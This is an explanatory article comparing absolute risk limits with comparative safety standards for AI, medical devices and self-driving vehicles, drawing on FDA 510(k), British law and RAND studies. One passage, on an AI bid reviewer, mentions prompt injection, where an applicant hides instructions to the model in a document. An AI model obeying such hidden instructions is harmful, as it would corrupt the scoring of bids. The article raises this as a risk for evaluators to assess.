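# Certifying AI systems by comparison with a human or an earlier system

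## Absolute and comparative safety standards

Certification by comparison means approving a new system because it is at least as safe as something people already accept, such as a human driver, an older medical device or last year's version of the same AI model. The alternative is for a regulator to set a fixed limit on risk, which the new system must stay under regardless of how safe existing systems are. Aviation and nuclear regulators use fixed limits, while those who approve medical devices and self-driving cars rely more on comparison. Companies and governments are now trying both approaches on AI, including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

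### Risk and the two formulas

Either approach needs a measure of risk. Engineers usually use the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*). Harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*).

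Risk depends on both likelihood and severity. A car that scrapes a bumper every week and a car that kills someone once in ten years are dangerous in different ways, and putting them on one scale requires deciding how many scraped bumpers are as bad as one death. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that regulators who count deaths more commonly set a separate limit on likelihood for each level of severity than a single limit on risk. For simplicity, R below represents risk as a single number.

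An absolute standard requires that risk stay below a fixed level, whatever other systems do:

R(new) ≤ T

An absolute standard compares the new system's risk, R(new), with a fixed threshold, T. Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator has two thresholds for the annual risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Industries that use two thresholds commonly require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

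Here, "absolute" means only that T does not depend on any other system, and T is above zero in all of these examples. Nolte and colleagues instead use the word for a notion of safety that tolerates no risk at all, which is a common meaning in everyday speech.

A comparative standard requires that a system be no riskier than a named baseline, or no riskier by more than a stated margin:

R(new) ≤ R(baseline) + margin

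The baseline is the human, product, model or state of the world with which the new system is compared. The margin is how much worse than the baseline the new system may be and still pass. With a margin of zero, the new system must be no worse than the baseline. Some standards require it to be better. One is "positive risk balance", a criterion for self-driving vehicles, which *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines as a lower risk of injury and death than that of a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human.

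Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, write the comparative test as Δ ≤ δ, where Δ is the difference in risk between the new system and its baseline, and δ is the margin. They add a required level of statistical confidence, because both risks are estimates. A short trial that finds no difference may still be unable to rule out a real difference several times larger than the margin.

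How much the margin matters is plain from their own case study. In a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of the two human reviewers who score suppliers' bids. Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% when both were human and 2.8% when one was the AI, so Δ was −0.2 percentage points and the new arrangement would have passed with no margin at all. But the margin that Lee and colleagues set was 5%. If that means percentage points, the AI could have pushed inconsistency to 8%, more than two and a half times the human figure, and still passed. (Nor is consistency the same as correctness, since two reviewers can agree on a bad score. Lee and colleagues used it because nobody knows the "true" score of a bid.)

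### One system, two verdicts

A system can pass an absolute standard and fail a comparative one, or the reverse. In a hypothetical case, a regulator measures a self-driving car's safety in serious crashes per million miles. It sets an absolute limit of 3.0 and also runs a comparative test, with human drivers as the baseline and a margin of 0.2.

| | City streets | Motorways |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate of the self-driving car | 4.0 | 1.2 |
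| Crash rate of human drivers | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Comparative test (human rate + 0.2) | 4.0 is below 5.2: pass | 1.2 is above 1.0: fail |
| Absolute test (limit of 3.0) | 4.0 is above 3.0: fail | 1.2 is below 3.0: pass |

In the city, the car is safer than human drivers but still too dangerous to meet the limit. Over ten million city miles, human drivers would have 50 serious crashes and the car would have 40. If a regulator enforces the limit and people still drive those miles themselves, there would be ten more serious crashes than if the car were allowed. On motorways, the car is well within the limit, but it would have 12 serious crashes over the same distance, compared with 8 for human drivers.

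The result under a comparative standard can also change while the car stays the same. Suppose better policing brings the human rate in the city down to 3.5. The car's rate is still 4.0, but it now has to be below 3.7, so the car fails. Human rates could fall like this in practice. The British government wants 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035, measured against 2022 to 2024, according to the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). A rule that compares cars with human drivers therefore has to specify which years' drivers are the benchmark.

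### The baselines in use

Five baselines come up repeatedly, each with at least one regime or practice built on it.

| Baseline | Where it is in use |
|---|---|
| A product already on the market | US clearance of medical devices |
| A human | British law on self-driving vehicles |
| A company's own earlier model | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| A rival company's model | Some AI companies' own safety policies |
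| The world before AI | Some AI companies' assessments of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline |

In the US, a new medical device passes the substantial equivalence test if it is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. European transport regulation has a similar principle, GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that under GAMAB a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

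Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses two comparisons. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for Britain's roads to be safer than they would have been without those vehicles. The first standard is higher than the average driver's safety, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The baseline for the second is the safety of the whole country's roads in a future without self-driving vehicles, which nobody will observe.

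The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act, requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a model is exempt if it is "already proven comparably safe", or if the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Ziosi and colleagues report that frontier developers have no common baseline for comparison and variously measure their models against human performance, their own previous model, competitors' models and earlier states of the world.

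A rule's wording does not always make clear whether its standard is absolute or comparative. UN and EU rules on automated driving set a comparative standard, although their requirement that vehicles be free of "unreasonable" risk sounds like a fixed limit. Nolte and colleagues point out that both sets of rules define unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. The same ambiguity can occur within a single proposal. Koessler and colleagues give, as an example of a risk threshold, a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. This rule compares the risk with the system to the risk without it, and the percentage points are the margin.

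### Safety cases

Many industries use a safety case to show that a system meets whichever standard applies. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt the method formally, in 1965. Carmakers and hospitals have since adopted it, and the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies. A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without human supervision, would require a safety case from every manufacturer.

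Lee and colleagues describe three components. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "this car stops for pedestrians at night". Evidence is what supports the claim, perhaps the results of several thousand night-time test runs. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, here the grounds for thinking that the test track resembles a real street in the rain. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument in between.

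A comparison can be the main claim of a safety case, as in "this model is at least as safe as the version we released before", or one of several supporting arguments. Lee and colleagues sketch a case of the second kind for a system that has just been updated. The main claim is absolute, that the system remains acceptably safe. The supporting arguments are that the developer followed a controlled process for making the change, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements from live use stay within limits the developer declared beforehand.

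Where the comparison sits in the safety argument matters because showing that a system is no riskier than the old version does not show that it is safe enough. That follows only if the old version was safe enough, which also has to be defended. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies related to AI safety cases and found that comparative claims frequently relied on a baseline without specifying whether anyone had assured its safety, or without giving a numerical threshold. When the comparison is only one of several supports, the other arguments can make up part of what is missing.

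Some comparisons use measured results, such as crash rates or error rates, while others infer safety from the similarity between two systems. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a developer infers that a new diagnostic tool is safe because it has the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface is new. This inference requires little or no new measurement of harm, and for a changed interface it is probably fine. But Lee and colleagues warn that it weakens as the two systems become less similar.

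### Before release and after

Certification is decided before release, based on tests, simulations and design documents, while monitoring begins once people are using the system. The British scheme for self-driving vehicles includes both. A vehicle needs type approval, which covers its technical standards, and then an authorisation confirming that it can drive safely and legally without a driver. Regulators then monitor its safety data and can impose sanctions, and the Secretary of State for Transport must assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year. The EU's Code of Practice follows a similar sequence for AI models. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, followed by monitoring and lighter tests for as long as the model is in use.

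Monitoring matters more for AI than for most machines. Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification, with AI systems that keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools. A comparison made at release applies only to the version tested, and a hospital or ministry that builds on another company's model may not learn that the model has changed. Feakins and colleagues go further and argue that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system is retired. They think too much work on AI safety cases looks only at the moment of deployment, whereas engineers' trust in aircraft rests on more than test flights without a crash.

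Monitoring also provides figures that regulators can only estimate at certification. The hypothetical car's city rate of 4.0 would be a forecast until the car had driven a great many city miles. The regulator could only then compare the car's actual rate with the limit, or with the rate for human drivers on the same streets in the same years.

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about which standard to use. Some would compare a new system with products already on the market, because those have a record of use. Others would compare it with the human whose work it takes over, because that human will keep doing the job if the regulator rejects the system. Defenders of absolute limits want a maximum level of risk that stays the same however bad the alternatives are. Still others accept comparison only if, for instance, the baseline stays fixed and someone has shown that its risk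 is acceptable.

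## The case for comparison with a product already on the market

Surgeons have fitted artificial knees for decades, so doctors already know a good deal about how they behave. When a company wants to sell a slightly different one, people who favour comparison with a product already on the market think the changes are what matter. They think most of the effort would be wasted if a regulator made the company prove the new knee safe from scratch.

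The largest working example is 510(k), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance procedure for medical devices. In the 2013 financial year, the FDA cleared 2,895 devices this way and approved only 44 by premarket approval, which requires a manufacturer to show independently that its device is safe and effective. These figures come from *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a defence of 510(k) by a lawyer in private practice. About two-thirds of devices, mostly simple ones, need neither 510(k) clearance nor premarket approval.

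### The 510(k) decision, step by step

The manufacturer names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and FDA reviewers work through a flowchart. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers and staff, applies the flowchart to a knee implant with a new coating.

Reviewers first check that the predicate qualifies. It may be a device sold before 28 May 1976 that does not need premarket approval, a device the FDA has moved down from its highest risk class, or one cleared through 510(k). A device the FDA has removed from the market does not qualify. The knee's manufacturer passes this check by naming a legally marketed knee implant with a different coating.

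The two devices must also have the same intended use, or general purpose. A plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone has the same intended use as a plate for fractures at its ends. But selling a device for destroying heart tissue as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, changes its intended use. The treatment needs a complex maze of lesions, which brings new dangers to the heart, and showing that it works would take a study of patients. The new knee does the same job as the old one, so it also meets this requirement.

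Reviewers then compare the two devices' materials, design, energy source and other technological features. If these are the same, the new device is substantially equivalent and the review ends. The new knee's coating has a different chemistry, so the review continues.

Reviewers next ask whether the difference raises different *questions* of safety and effectiveness. For a knee implant with a new coating, they would ask whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed. Both questions applied to the old coating too, so the knee passes this step. A laser for dissecting embryos fails if its predicate is a mechanical tool, because reviewers must ask whether heat might harm the embryo, a question that didn't apply to the mechanical tool. Good test results would not change this outcome, since reviewers consider performance data only after this step.

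For the knee, FDA reviewers now decide whether the manufacturer's test methods are acceptable and whether the results show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer can use the test methods used for a hip implant that already has the new coating, although the hip implant cannot be the predicate. The law requires the FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence needed to decide. Reviewers consider written descriptions first, then laboratory tests, then animal studies, and clinical data only if the rest is not enough. In 2014 the main review office was requesting clinical data for fewer than 10% of submissions.

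A company that fails for lack of data can apply again with more. If the device has no suitable predicate, or raises new questions, it goes into the highest risk class and needs premarket approval. New types of device that carry only low or moderate risk can instead use a route called De Novo. A device allowed onto the market this way can then be a predicate for others.

In the earlier notation, the test is R(new) ≤ R(predicate), with no margin. But reviewers seldom quantify either value. They look for differences between the devices and ask how each one affects safety.

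### Where the first predicates came from

Before 1976, American companies could sell a new medical device without the FDA's permission. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, caused serious infections and a few deaths, and people were also worried about pacemakers and heart valves. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sorted devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest, Class III, would need premarket approval. The FDA would write performance standards for the middle group, Class II.

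Hospitals needed the devices already in use while the FDA reviewed them, so Congress let those devices stay on sale. It also allowed new devices onto the market if they were substantially equivalent to the old ones. The Supreme Court explained in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) that this kept the makers of the old devices from having the market to themselves while competitors waited for approval, and kept improvements to existing devices from being delayed. The first predicates were therefore whatever devices were on sale on 28 May 1976.

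Congress expected 510(k) to play a small and temporary role. According to Shapiro, the FDA took 14 years just to classify the existing types of device. It adopted a procedure for writing performance standards in 1980 and then issued very few. *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (Kessler and Phillips, 2010) gives the example of surgical mesh, which reinforces weak tissue. Three expert panels recommended performance standards for mesh, but over 34 years the FDA cleared 547 mesh products and never made the standard a priority.

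The agency also lacked the resources to send every device through premarket approval. In 1987 Congress heard that a premarket approval review took an average of 1,200 staff hours, compared with 20 for a 510(k) review. Kessler and Phillips attribute the modern 510(k) programme to the shortages of standards and resources.

The FDA widened the route by reading "substantially equivalent" broadly and by accepting predicates that had themselves been cleared through 510(k). *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) reports that by 1989 the agency feared a court would reject this reading, and that in 1990 it persuaded Congress to write it into law. The new wording also made clear that a device could be better than its predicate and still count as equivalent. Shapiro concludes that officials made something good out of a bad statute.

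Comparison prevailed because nobody could withdraw the devices of 1976 and the standards that should have replaced it did not exist, not because anyone had examined those devices and found them safe. Defenders of comparison have several better arguments for it than this history.

### Equivalence and safety in *Medtronic v. Lohr*

The first difficulty for supporters of this approach is a Supreme Court judgment. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Medtronic had told the FDA in October 1982 that it intended to sell the lead as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, and the FDA had agreed by the end of November. When Lohr sued under Florida law, Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the lead barred her claim.

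The Supreme Court let her claim of negligent design go ahead. Quoting the lower court, it described 510(k) as "focused on equivalence, not safety". Nobody had formally reviewed the lead's design for safety under the 1976 law, and the FDA had warned Medtronic by letter not to present the clearance as official approval. The Court also quoted a commentator's objection that if the earlier device is dangerous, the later one may be too.

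Shapiro replies that the Court was describing the 1982 procedure. Since then Congress has defined equivalence, and a submission can include thousands of pages of test data. He says the 20-hour figure is now "mythical". He also points out that a clearance places the new device within a type the FDA has already classified, and that by law a type belongs in Class I or II only if the controls on it give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA took much the same position in 2014.

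In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the amended law and still agreed with the Court. It found that 510(k) clearance shows only that a device is equivalent to another device, whose own safety may never have been assessed.

Shapiro is right that reviewers now examine the safety of whatever has changed. For what has not changed, the FDA says it relies in part on its earlier conclusions about the predicate. But Shapiro reports that the panels behind the early classifications generally judged types of device without looking at particular products in detail, so assurance about the unchanged parts has to come largely from years of use. Shapiro accepts this and thinks nearly four decades of clinical experience are enough.

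### Why start from a product in use

Years of use can reveal harms that no trial would be large enough to find. Suppose a company tests a new knee implant on 300 patients and none of the implants breaks. That rules out a breakage rate above about 1 in 100, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a breakage. But if surgeons have fitted an older model 200,000 times, and hospitals have reported every breakage, ten reports mean a rate of about 1 in 20,000. A company that changes only the older model's coating can start from that record.

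Shapiro argues that for most low- and moderate-risk devices, reviewers can take safety apart and consider the elements separately: sterility, electrical safety, mechanical strength, the body's reaction to the materials. If the risks simply add up, the shared ones cancel:

R(new) − R(predicate) = (shared + new parts) − (shared + old parts) = new parts − old parts

A reviewer can then compare the two devices without knowing the risk they share. But this assumes that each device's total risk is the shared risk plus the risk from its own features. A new coating might loosen a joint that was reliable with the old coating, so the joint's risk would no longer be the same in both devices. The FDA may therefore ask for tests of the whole device as well as the new feature.

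A predicate also sets a standard for what counts as good enough. Shapiro writes that with premarket approval, the company and the FDA often spend much of the review agreeing on which results would be acceptable, especially for the first device of its kind. With 510(k), they can look at how the predicate performs.

Fairness is another argument for comparison. If two products are equally safe, it is hard to justify giving the first a cheap, quick review and its later competitor an expensive one. Shapiro likens 510(k) to the common law, where judges follow earlier decisions. The FDA cannot simply disregard a past clearance, so companies can study what it has accepted and plan accordingly. Reviewers still have room for judgement. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld the FDA's refusal to treat extracting stem cells from fat as the same use as extracting cells from blood or bone marrow.

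Following precedent also means repeating past mistakes unless somebody corrects them. The FDA can move a whole type of device into a higher class when new evidence shows that the type is riskier than it had thought. It can also rescind individual clearances, and by 2014 it had rescinded about 100, for reasons that included serious safety problems and fraudulent data. That is a small number for a programme with more than 300,000 clearances. It could mean that mistakes are rare or that the FDA seldom re-examines its clearances, and researchers have used recall records to study the question.

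Small improvements also reach patients sooner. When one company adds a feature and shows that it does no harm, the next company only has to address the difference between that feature and its own. Premarket approval does not allow this, because the FDA generally cannot use one company's data to assess another's device without permission. Written standards require a committee's agreement and start to go out of date at once, whereas every clearance adds a new predicate. In a sample of 200 clearances, Shapiro found that the median predicate was 53 months old.

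European device law shows that there was an alternative to comparison. According to Kessler and Phillips, each product has to meet a list of "essential principles" on its own evidence, regardless of how it compares with products already on sale. But manufacturers also have to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they reduce risks, so what other products achieve still affects the standard a new one has to meet.

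As with the self-driving car on city streets, it matters what people will use if the regulator says no. If the FDA turns away a new device that is as safe as the old one, doctors will keep using the old one and patients will be no safer. That assumes the old device is still on sale. The Institute of Medicine reported an FDA estimate that 29% of cleared devices had never reached the market or were no longer available, but companies could still use them as predicates. If the FDA turns away a copy of a device that nobody sells any more, patients might well end up with something better.

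### When nobody knows the right answer

Sometimes evaluators can't measure a system's risk directly because nobody can say which of its decisions were right. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MARIA* that evaluators should then compare the new system with the existing one rather than try to measure absolute risk. The baseline can be a human process or a product.

They describe four ways in which the right answer, or "ground truth", can be missing. It may be unknowable. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done on bail. It may arrive years late, as when an approved supplier turns out to be a fraud. It may cost too much, since no conference could pay three experts to spend five hours on every research paper. Or an organisation may not collect it, perhaps because it would rather not know how accurate its staff are.

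Chen and colleagues define marginal risk separately for safety, fairness, privacy, cost and other matters. They cannot observe these risks, so they use substitutes. Evaluators can check whether a system gives the same answer when they repeat or reword a question, measure its performance on set tasks, or have two systems compete in structured games, such as trying to persuade each other. One system beats another overall only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If the results conflict, evaluators record the two as incomparable.

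The researchers tried part of the method on a proposal to replace one of two human reviewers with an AI model, much like the bid-scoring pilot described earlier. They ran the model ten times on each application. Both the humans and the model were consistent, but the model agreed with the human reviewers less than the humans agreed with each other, and its scores may have slightly favoured large suppliers. Using the model saved time but created a new danger, prompt injection, in which an applicant hides instructions to the model in a document.

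This is a good argument for comparison when the alternative is no evaluation, but comparison removes less of the need for ground truth than the framework's name suggests. A reviewer who always makes the same mistake is consistent, and agreement with human reviewers is reassuring only if the humans are usually right. Chen and colleagues assume that the human process carries tolerable risk and that the AI brings no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. The second assumption is similar to the FDA's question about whether a new technology raises different questions of safety. The FDA makes reviewers answer that question before they compare performance, and prompt injection is a reason for evaluators of AI to do the same.

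### French transport and American cars without pedals

The French transport principle GAMAB applies the same idea to whole systems. French regulations now call it GAME, for "globally at least equivalent". STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains the principle's use for urban guided transport and secondary railways in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), and for driverless road services in *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025).

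"Globally" means that the operator can offset a weakness in one part of the system with an improvement elsewhere, or with stricter maintenance, if it can justify the exchange. But the operator of a driverless bus cannot claim credit for accidents avoided because passengers leave their cars at home. "At least equivalent" means that the system must be at least as safe as comparable existing systems, taking into account experience in service and advances in engineering practice since those systems were designed.

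Where a regulation or recognised technical standard covers a hazard, STRMTG gives it priority over comparison with another system. Otherwise, the operator can list every difference from a reference system and show that none of them reduces safety. The reference system must have run for at least two years with good results, and equivalence to a system with a poor safety record is not enough. If no comparable system exists, the operator must analyse the risks in detail.

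STRMTG is also more cautious than Shapiro about assessing safety component by component. It holds that proving each component safe does not prove the whole system safe, because components interact with each other and with their surroundings. Every route therefore needs its own safety analysis, even when the same vehicle already runs safely elsewhere.

In the US, carmakers can use comparison to seek exemptions from standards that assume a human driver. The federal brake standard for cars, for example, requires a foot control, so a car without pedals fails it however well it stops. Under Part 555 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for a temporary exemption. One ground is that the standard would prevent it from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles. An exemption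 on this ground covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and lasts up to two years, though the manufacturer can apply to renew it.

The cap limits the harm if the comparison turns out to be wrong, and the exempted vehicles meanwhile build up a record on the road. A 510(k) clearance has no such general cap on sales. The agency first exempted a driverless vehicle under Part 555 in 2020, when it allowed Nuro to run small delivery vehicles without mirrors or a conventional windscreen. The vehicles carried nobody, so there was no driver who needed mirrors. Nuro used a different ground, for low-emission vehicles, which requires that the exemption not unreasonably lower safety.

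### AI-enabled devices and planned updates

Most AI-enabled medical devices in the US have reached the market through 510(k). The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,000 entries in 2025. A typical line of similar devices begins with a De Novo decision. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorized software that examines brain scans and alerts a specialist to a suspected stroke, and other companies could then use it as a predicate for their own alert software.

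Software of this kind is harder to compare than a knee coating. Two programs can have the same purpose and similar designs, yet miss strokes in different patients because their developers trained them on different scans. A description of the technology will not show this difference. The FDA recognised a version of the problem in 2014, when it advised that a change in how software analyses a patient's body may need testing on patients to show that it performs as well as the previous version.

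Updates create a further difficulty because a manufacturer ordinarily needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for a company that wants to retrain its model every few months. In December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA review changes before the manufacturer makes them. For AI-enabled software, the plan describes the intended changes and how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new submission, but needs one for significant changes outside the plan.

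For example, a company that makes stroke-alert software might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the updated version to detect at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans, and to do no worse than the cleared version in any age group. The fixed minimum matters as well as the comparison, because if each update were compared only with the one before it, accuracy could drop a little every time.

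Congress also required that a predicate be the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one the manufacturer later changed under its plan. A competitor therefore cannot base its own clearance on an update that FDA reviewers never examined individually.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance asking makers of AI-enabled devices for more information about their training and test data, performance in different groups of patients, and plans for monitoring after release. That August it reissued its guidance on change control plans. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions and widened the range of products it does not intend to regulate as devices, so companies can sell more of this software without a predicate.

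## The case for comparison with a human

A driverless taxi usually replaces a taxi with a driver. If a regulator rejects it, most of its would-be passengers will still make their journeys, but with human drivers. Rejecting the driverless taxi therefore means accepting the risk of human drivers, so the regulator should consider both risks when deciding.

In the hypothetical city described earlier, keeping the self-driving car off the streets meant ten more serious crashes over ten million miles. Real roads are dangerous enough for the argument to matter. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016 and attributes over 90% of crashes to human error. The human-error figure supports the argument less than it seems to, because a machine that never gets drunk or tired may still make mistakes that people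 don't.

### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated how many deaths a strict standard would cause. They compared a policy that lets companies sell self-driving cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that make companies wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. They ran their model on 500 possible futures, and RAND's summary describes two of them.

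| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Self-driving cars reach 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves 520,000 more lives than waiting in this pair. Over the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any of the futures Kalra and Groves examined, and at best it led to a similar total. In the short term, early release did better in most but not all futures.

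Very little of the benefit comes from the first cars. If cars that are 10% safer drove 5% of American miles, they would prevent about 185 of 37,000 deaths a year (37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10). The larger reductions in deaths come later and depend on two assumptions. Kalra and Groves assume that the cars learn from experience on the road, so wider use makes them safer sooner. In the early-release future, the cars go from 10% to about 90% safer in 15 years. They also assume that people take decades to switch to the new cars, so an earlier release puts more of them on the road in, say, 2050.

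In the two futures above, buyers' slow switch probably matters more than the learning. Companies that wait still have a nearly perfect car by 2040, only five years after the others. But they start selling 20 years later, and adoption doesn't catch up by 2070 even though buyers then switch faster.

The industry has since developed differently. Waymo, for instance, runs its own taxis instead of selling cars to the public, and has reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Its cars gained their experience on public roads, which supports Kalra and Groves's view that perfection shouldn't be a condition of release, but one company controls the fleet and can withdraw it. A regulator can therefore allow learning on the road without allowing mass sales of a car that drives barely better than a person.

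The premise that a person would otherwise drive may also be false. Some passengers would have taken a train, and some would have stayed at home. Suppose self-driving cars cause 10% fewer deaths per mile, but are so convenient that people travel 20% further by car. If they replaced all human driving, deaths would rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Kalra and Groves's model includes changes in how much people travel, and a regulator who relies on the premise needs to consider these changes too.

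Public reaction is harder to model. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, even if the car involved was relatively safe, and that this might cost more lives than anything else. She concluded that the right moment for release probably lies somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. That is a more cautious position than her report's title suggests. (Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, the company whose delivery vehicles later received the American exemption described above. RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.)

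### Positive risk balance

On its own, the learning argument could justify releasing cars that are slightly worse than human drivers. If early miles make later cars much safer, an early release might cause extra deaths now but prevent a greater number later. Kalra herself asked whether cars should be on the road while they are "like teenage drivers".

An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister had ruled this out a few months earlier. In June 2017 it published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. One of them holds that the state may license automated systems only if they promise to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. In the notation used earlier:

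R(new) < R(human driving)

The rule requires the new system to be better but doesn't specify by how much. The system must meet this standard when the state grants the licence, so a company cannot offset extra deaths this year against lives it expects to save in 2050.

The commission used the same comparison to argue that, if the balance is positive, risks that no available technology can remove don't justify keeping automated driving off the road. It added that introducing such systems might even be ethically required where they could reduce harm. But it also put protecting individuals ahead of overall benefit, and a positive balance across the population doesn't guarantee that protection.

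Positive risk balance is easy to defend as a minimum requirement. It is less satisfactory as the only one, because a car that is 1% safer than human driving passes even if its maker could cheaply have made it 30% safer. The commission's stated aim was to keep reducing harm until there was none, so it evidently did not think a company's duty ended once its car was licensed.

### Three candidate standards in Britain

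"Safer than human driving" still leaves lawmakers to choose which humans. In a review that ended in January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered three answers. A self-driving vehicle could be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

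Suppose a self-driving car hits a child who runs out from between parked cars. Under the competent-and-careful standard, investigators would ask whether a good driver would have slowed down beforehand or stopped in time. The no-fault standard is stricter, since any collision that was the car's fault would count against it, including the kind that good drivers occasionally cause. If the car only has to be safer than average, one collision is very weak evidence of whether it meets the standard, and regulators would have to compare the records of many cars with those of many people.

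Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. Some thought all three standards were too low. The commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard. The government of the day then proposed holding self-driving vehicles to the standard of driving the law expects of people, "competent and careful". In its consultation, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions.

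Parliament settled part of the question in section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. The first is for the vehicles' safety to be "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. The second is to make roads safer overall, which is close to the German test but applied to a whole country.

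A system can meet one of these aims and fail the other. Suppose careful drivers have 3 serious crashes per million miles and average drivers have 5. A self-driving car with a rate of 4 would make the roads safer by replacing average drivers, but it would fail the first aim. A self-driving bus with a rate of 3 would match careful drivers, but it would make the roads more dangerous if it replaced professional drivers with a rate of 2. To meet both aims, the government has to consider which drivers the machine would replace as well as how well it drives.

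### The choice of "equivalent" over "higher"

The words "equivalent to, or higher than" left ministers to choose between the two standards. In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed "equivalent" as a minimum and gave its reasons in *Automated vehicles*.

The department's first reason is that careful and competent driving is better than average driving, so vehicles that match it should make the roads safer. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, made a similar argument in comments on draft rules for automated driving. It welcomed the reference to competent and careful driving. It also wants the rules to require more safety than recent accident data show, so that automation makes the roads safer.

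The department also argues that nobody has defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one. When it asked people what better-than-careful driving would look like, they mostly described the same behaviour as for careful driving. This reason is weaker, because the department acknowledges that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. Vagueness therefore counts against an equivalent standard as well as a higher one.

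The remaining reasons concern delay. The UN regulation on automated driving uses the competent and careful driver as its benchmark, and a stricter British standard could require companies to provide extra evidence. The department expects this to slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits.

This is Kalra and Groves's argument on a much smaller scale. Their largest estimates assumed that cars would be kept off the market for many years until they were nearly perfect. A somewhat stricter British standard might delay deployment by a few months, in a country where no self-driving vehicles yet operate at scale. The shorter the delay, the less a higher standard would have to improve safety to justify the wait.

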